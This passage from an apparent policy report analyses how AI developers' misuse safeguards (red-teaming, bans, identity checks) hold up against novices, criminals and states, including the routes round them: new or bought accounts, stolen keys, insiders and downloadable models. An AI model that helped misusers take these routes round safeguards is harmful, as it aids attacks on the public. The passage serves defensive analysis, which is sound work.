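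The test continues after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses and share them. The developer in the example keeps red-teamers searching, lets them use what they find on social media and black markets, and buys jailbreaks there if a novice could afford them. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak became public. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough, though it would not be for a harm that someone could cause within days.

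They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and admit some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose numbers that err on the safe side. Two of its limits matter a great deal for determined misusers. It covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It also works poorly where a few answers are enough to do serious damage.

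The argument also depends on identity checks. The hypothetical developer uses something like login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, so that a banned novice has trouble opening a new account. If a developer let banned users return with a new email address, the team that tests bans would assign a much smaller time penalty, and the developer might not be able to make the argument at all.

### Turning to another model

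A misuser can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and no company can ban him from one that runs on his own computer. Such a model may be easy to find, since the downloadable DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the dangerous biology questions in tests by Marshall and colleagues.

The protection therefore lasts only as long as the restricted model stays ahead. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models (those with downloadable weights) trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its estimate from about a year earlier was roughly twelve months. The two estimates used different methods, so they don't show that the gap shrank that quickly. Both predate the restricted models of 2026 and measure general ability, which may be a poor guide to ability in virology or cyberattacks.

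Even so, no safeguard can delay a misuser for longer than it takes an equally capable open model to appear. A misuser who faces 600 days of bans can wait for that model instead, and if it appears after three months, his real delay is about three months. Bans that would keep him out for longer than that add no further delay.

Distillation may shorten the lag. Anthropic argues that models copied from Claude are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if their makers publish the weights. This is plausible, but the three campaigns targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, so the copied abilities would help with a cyberattack more directly than with a biological one.

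In the calculation that Clymer and colleagues propose, a developer counts only the risk its own model adds. A rival's weak safeguards can therefore lower the standard the developer has to meet, as they can under Google's framework. Each company could then estimate its own contribution correctly while the total risk kept rising.

A developer cannot withdraw a rival's model, but it can give defenders a head start before rivals catch up, as Google does with Fairwind. In the terms Clymer and colleagues use, this lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does, whichever model the attacker uses.

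### Who would be stopped

How much these obstacles matter depends on the misuser's patience, money and fear of being caught:

| Misuser | Likely way round | Main obstacle | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive novice | A second account, or none | Refusals and a quick ban | Usually stopped, if the harm takes many answers |
| Patient individual | A downloadable model, or a genuine credential | Identity checks and fear of the police | Delayed by months at most, sometimes deterred |
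| Criminal group | Bought accounts and stolen keys | Cost, and detection of large volumes | A higher price for each attack |
| State | Networks of accounts, insiders, its own models | Investigation and weight security | Little delay, some exposure |

An impulsive novice acts on anger or curiosity and loses interest within days. A refusal may be enough to stop them, and a 20-day delay almost certainly is. Clymer and colleagues leave such people out of their estimate because they assume that nobody causes large-scale harm with less than two weeks' work. That is reasonable for a pathogen but less so for a cyberattack, where an AI agent might do most of the work in an afternoon. For an attack that fast, the developer has to block the answer, because a ban would come too late.

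Vetting matters most for the patient individual, who has one real identity and probably fears prison. If each of his 20 bans carried a 5% chance of a visit from the police, he would have a 64% chance of at least one visit (1 − 0.95²⁰). That should worry him more than the lost time. But he can avoid the risk by running a downloadable model at home, and if he is willing to wait, he gives up only the most recent advances. He is more dangerous if he is a scientist or security specialist who already qualifies for approval. The checks then don't stop him, and the developer has to rely on noticing that his requests no longer fit his stated work.

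Criminal groups treat bans as a business expense. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes a market built to supply accounts to customers like them, and they can also buy stolen keys. If a fraud operation needed 10,000 answers and lost an account on one request in ten, it would go through 1,000 accounts, which would cost $260 at the American price and $4,930 at the Japanese price. Neither sum would stop a gang that steals millions, though the second might make petty fraud unprofitable. Large operations are also easier to detect, because cross-account detectors are best at finding thousands of similar requests. A developer can reasonably hope to raise criminals' costs and give investigators evidence.

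States can use all of these routes at once. Their hackers return after bans, as APT42 appears to have done with Gemini. States can also place a qualified employee at an approved partner, pay for thousands of accounts, or fund a model of their own. They are also the most likely to steal model weights, and a stolen copy has no account to monitor. Account-level detection is still useful against states because it can reveal their targets and tools, as it did with TEMP.Zagros. Against a state, vetting mainly protects the newest restricted models' lead over models the state can already run.
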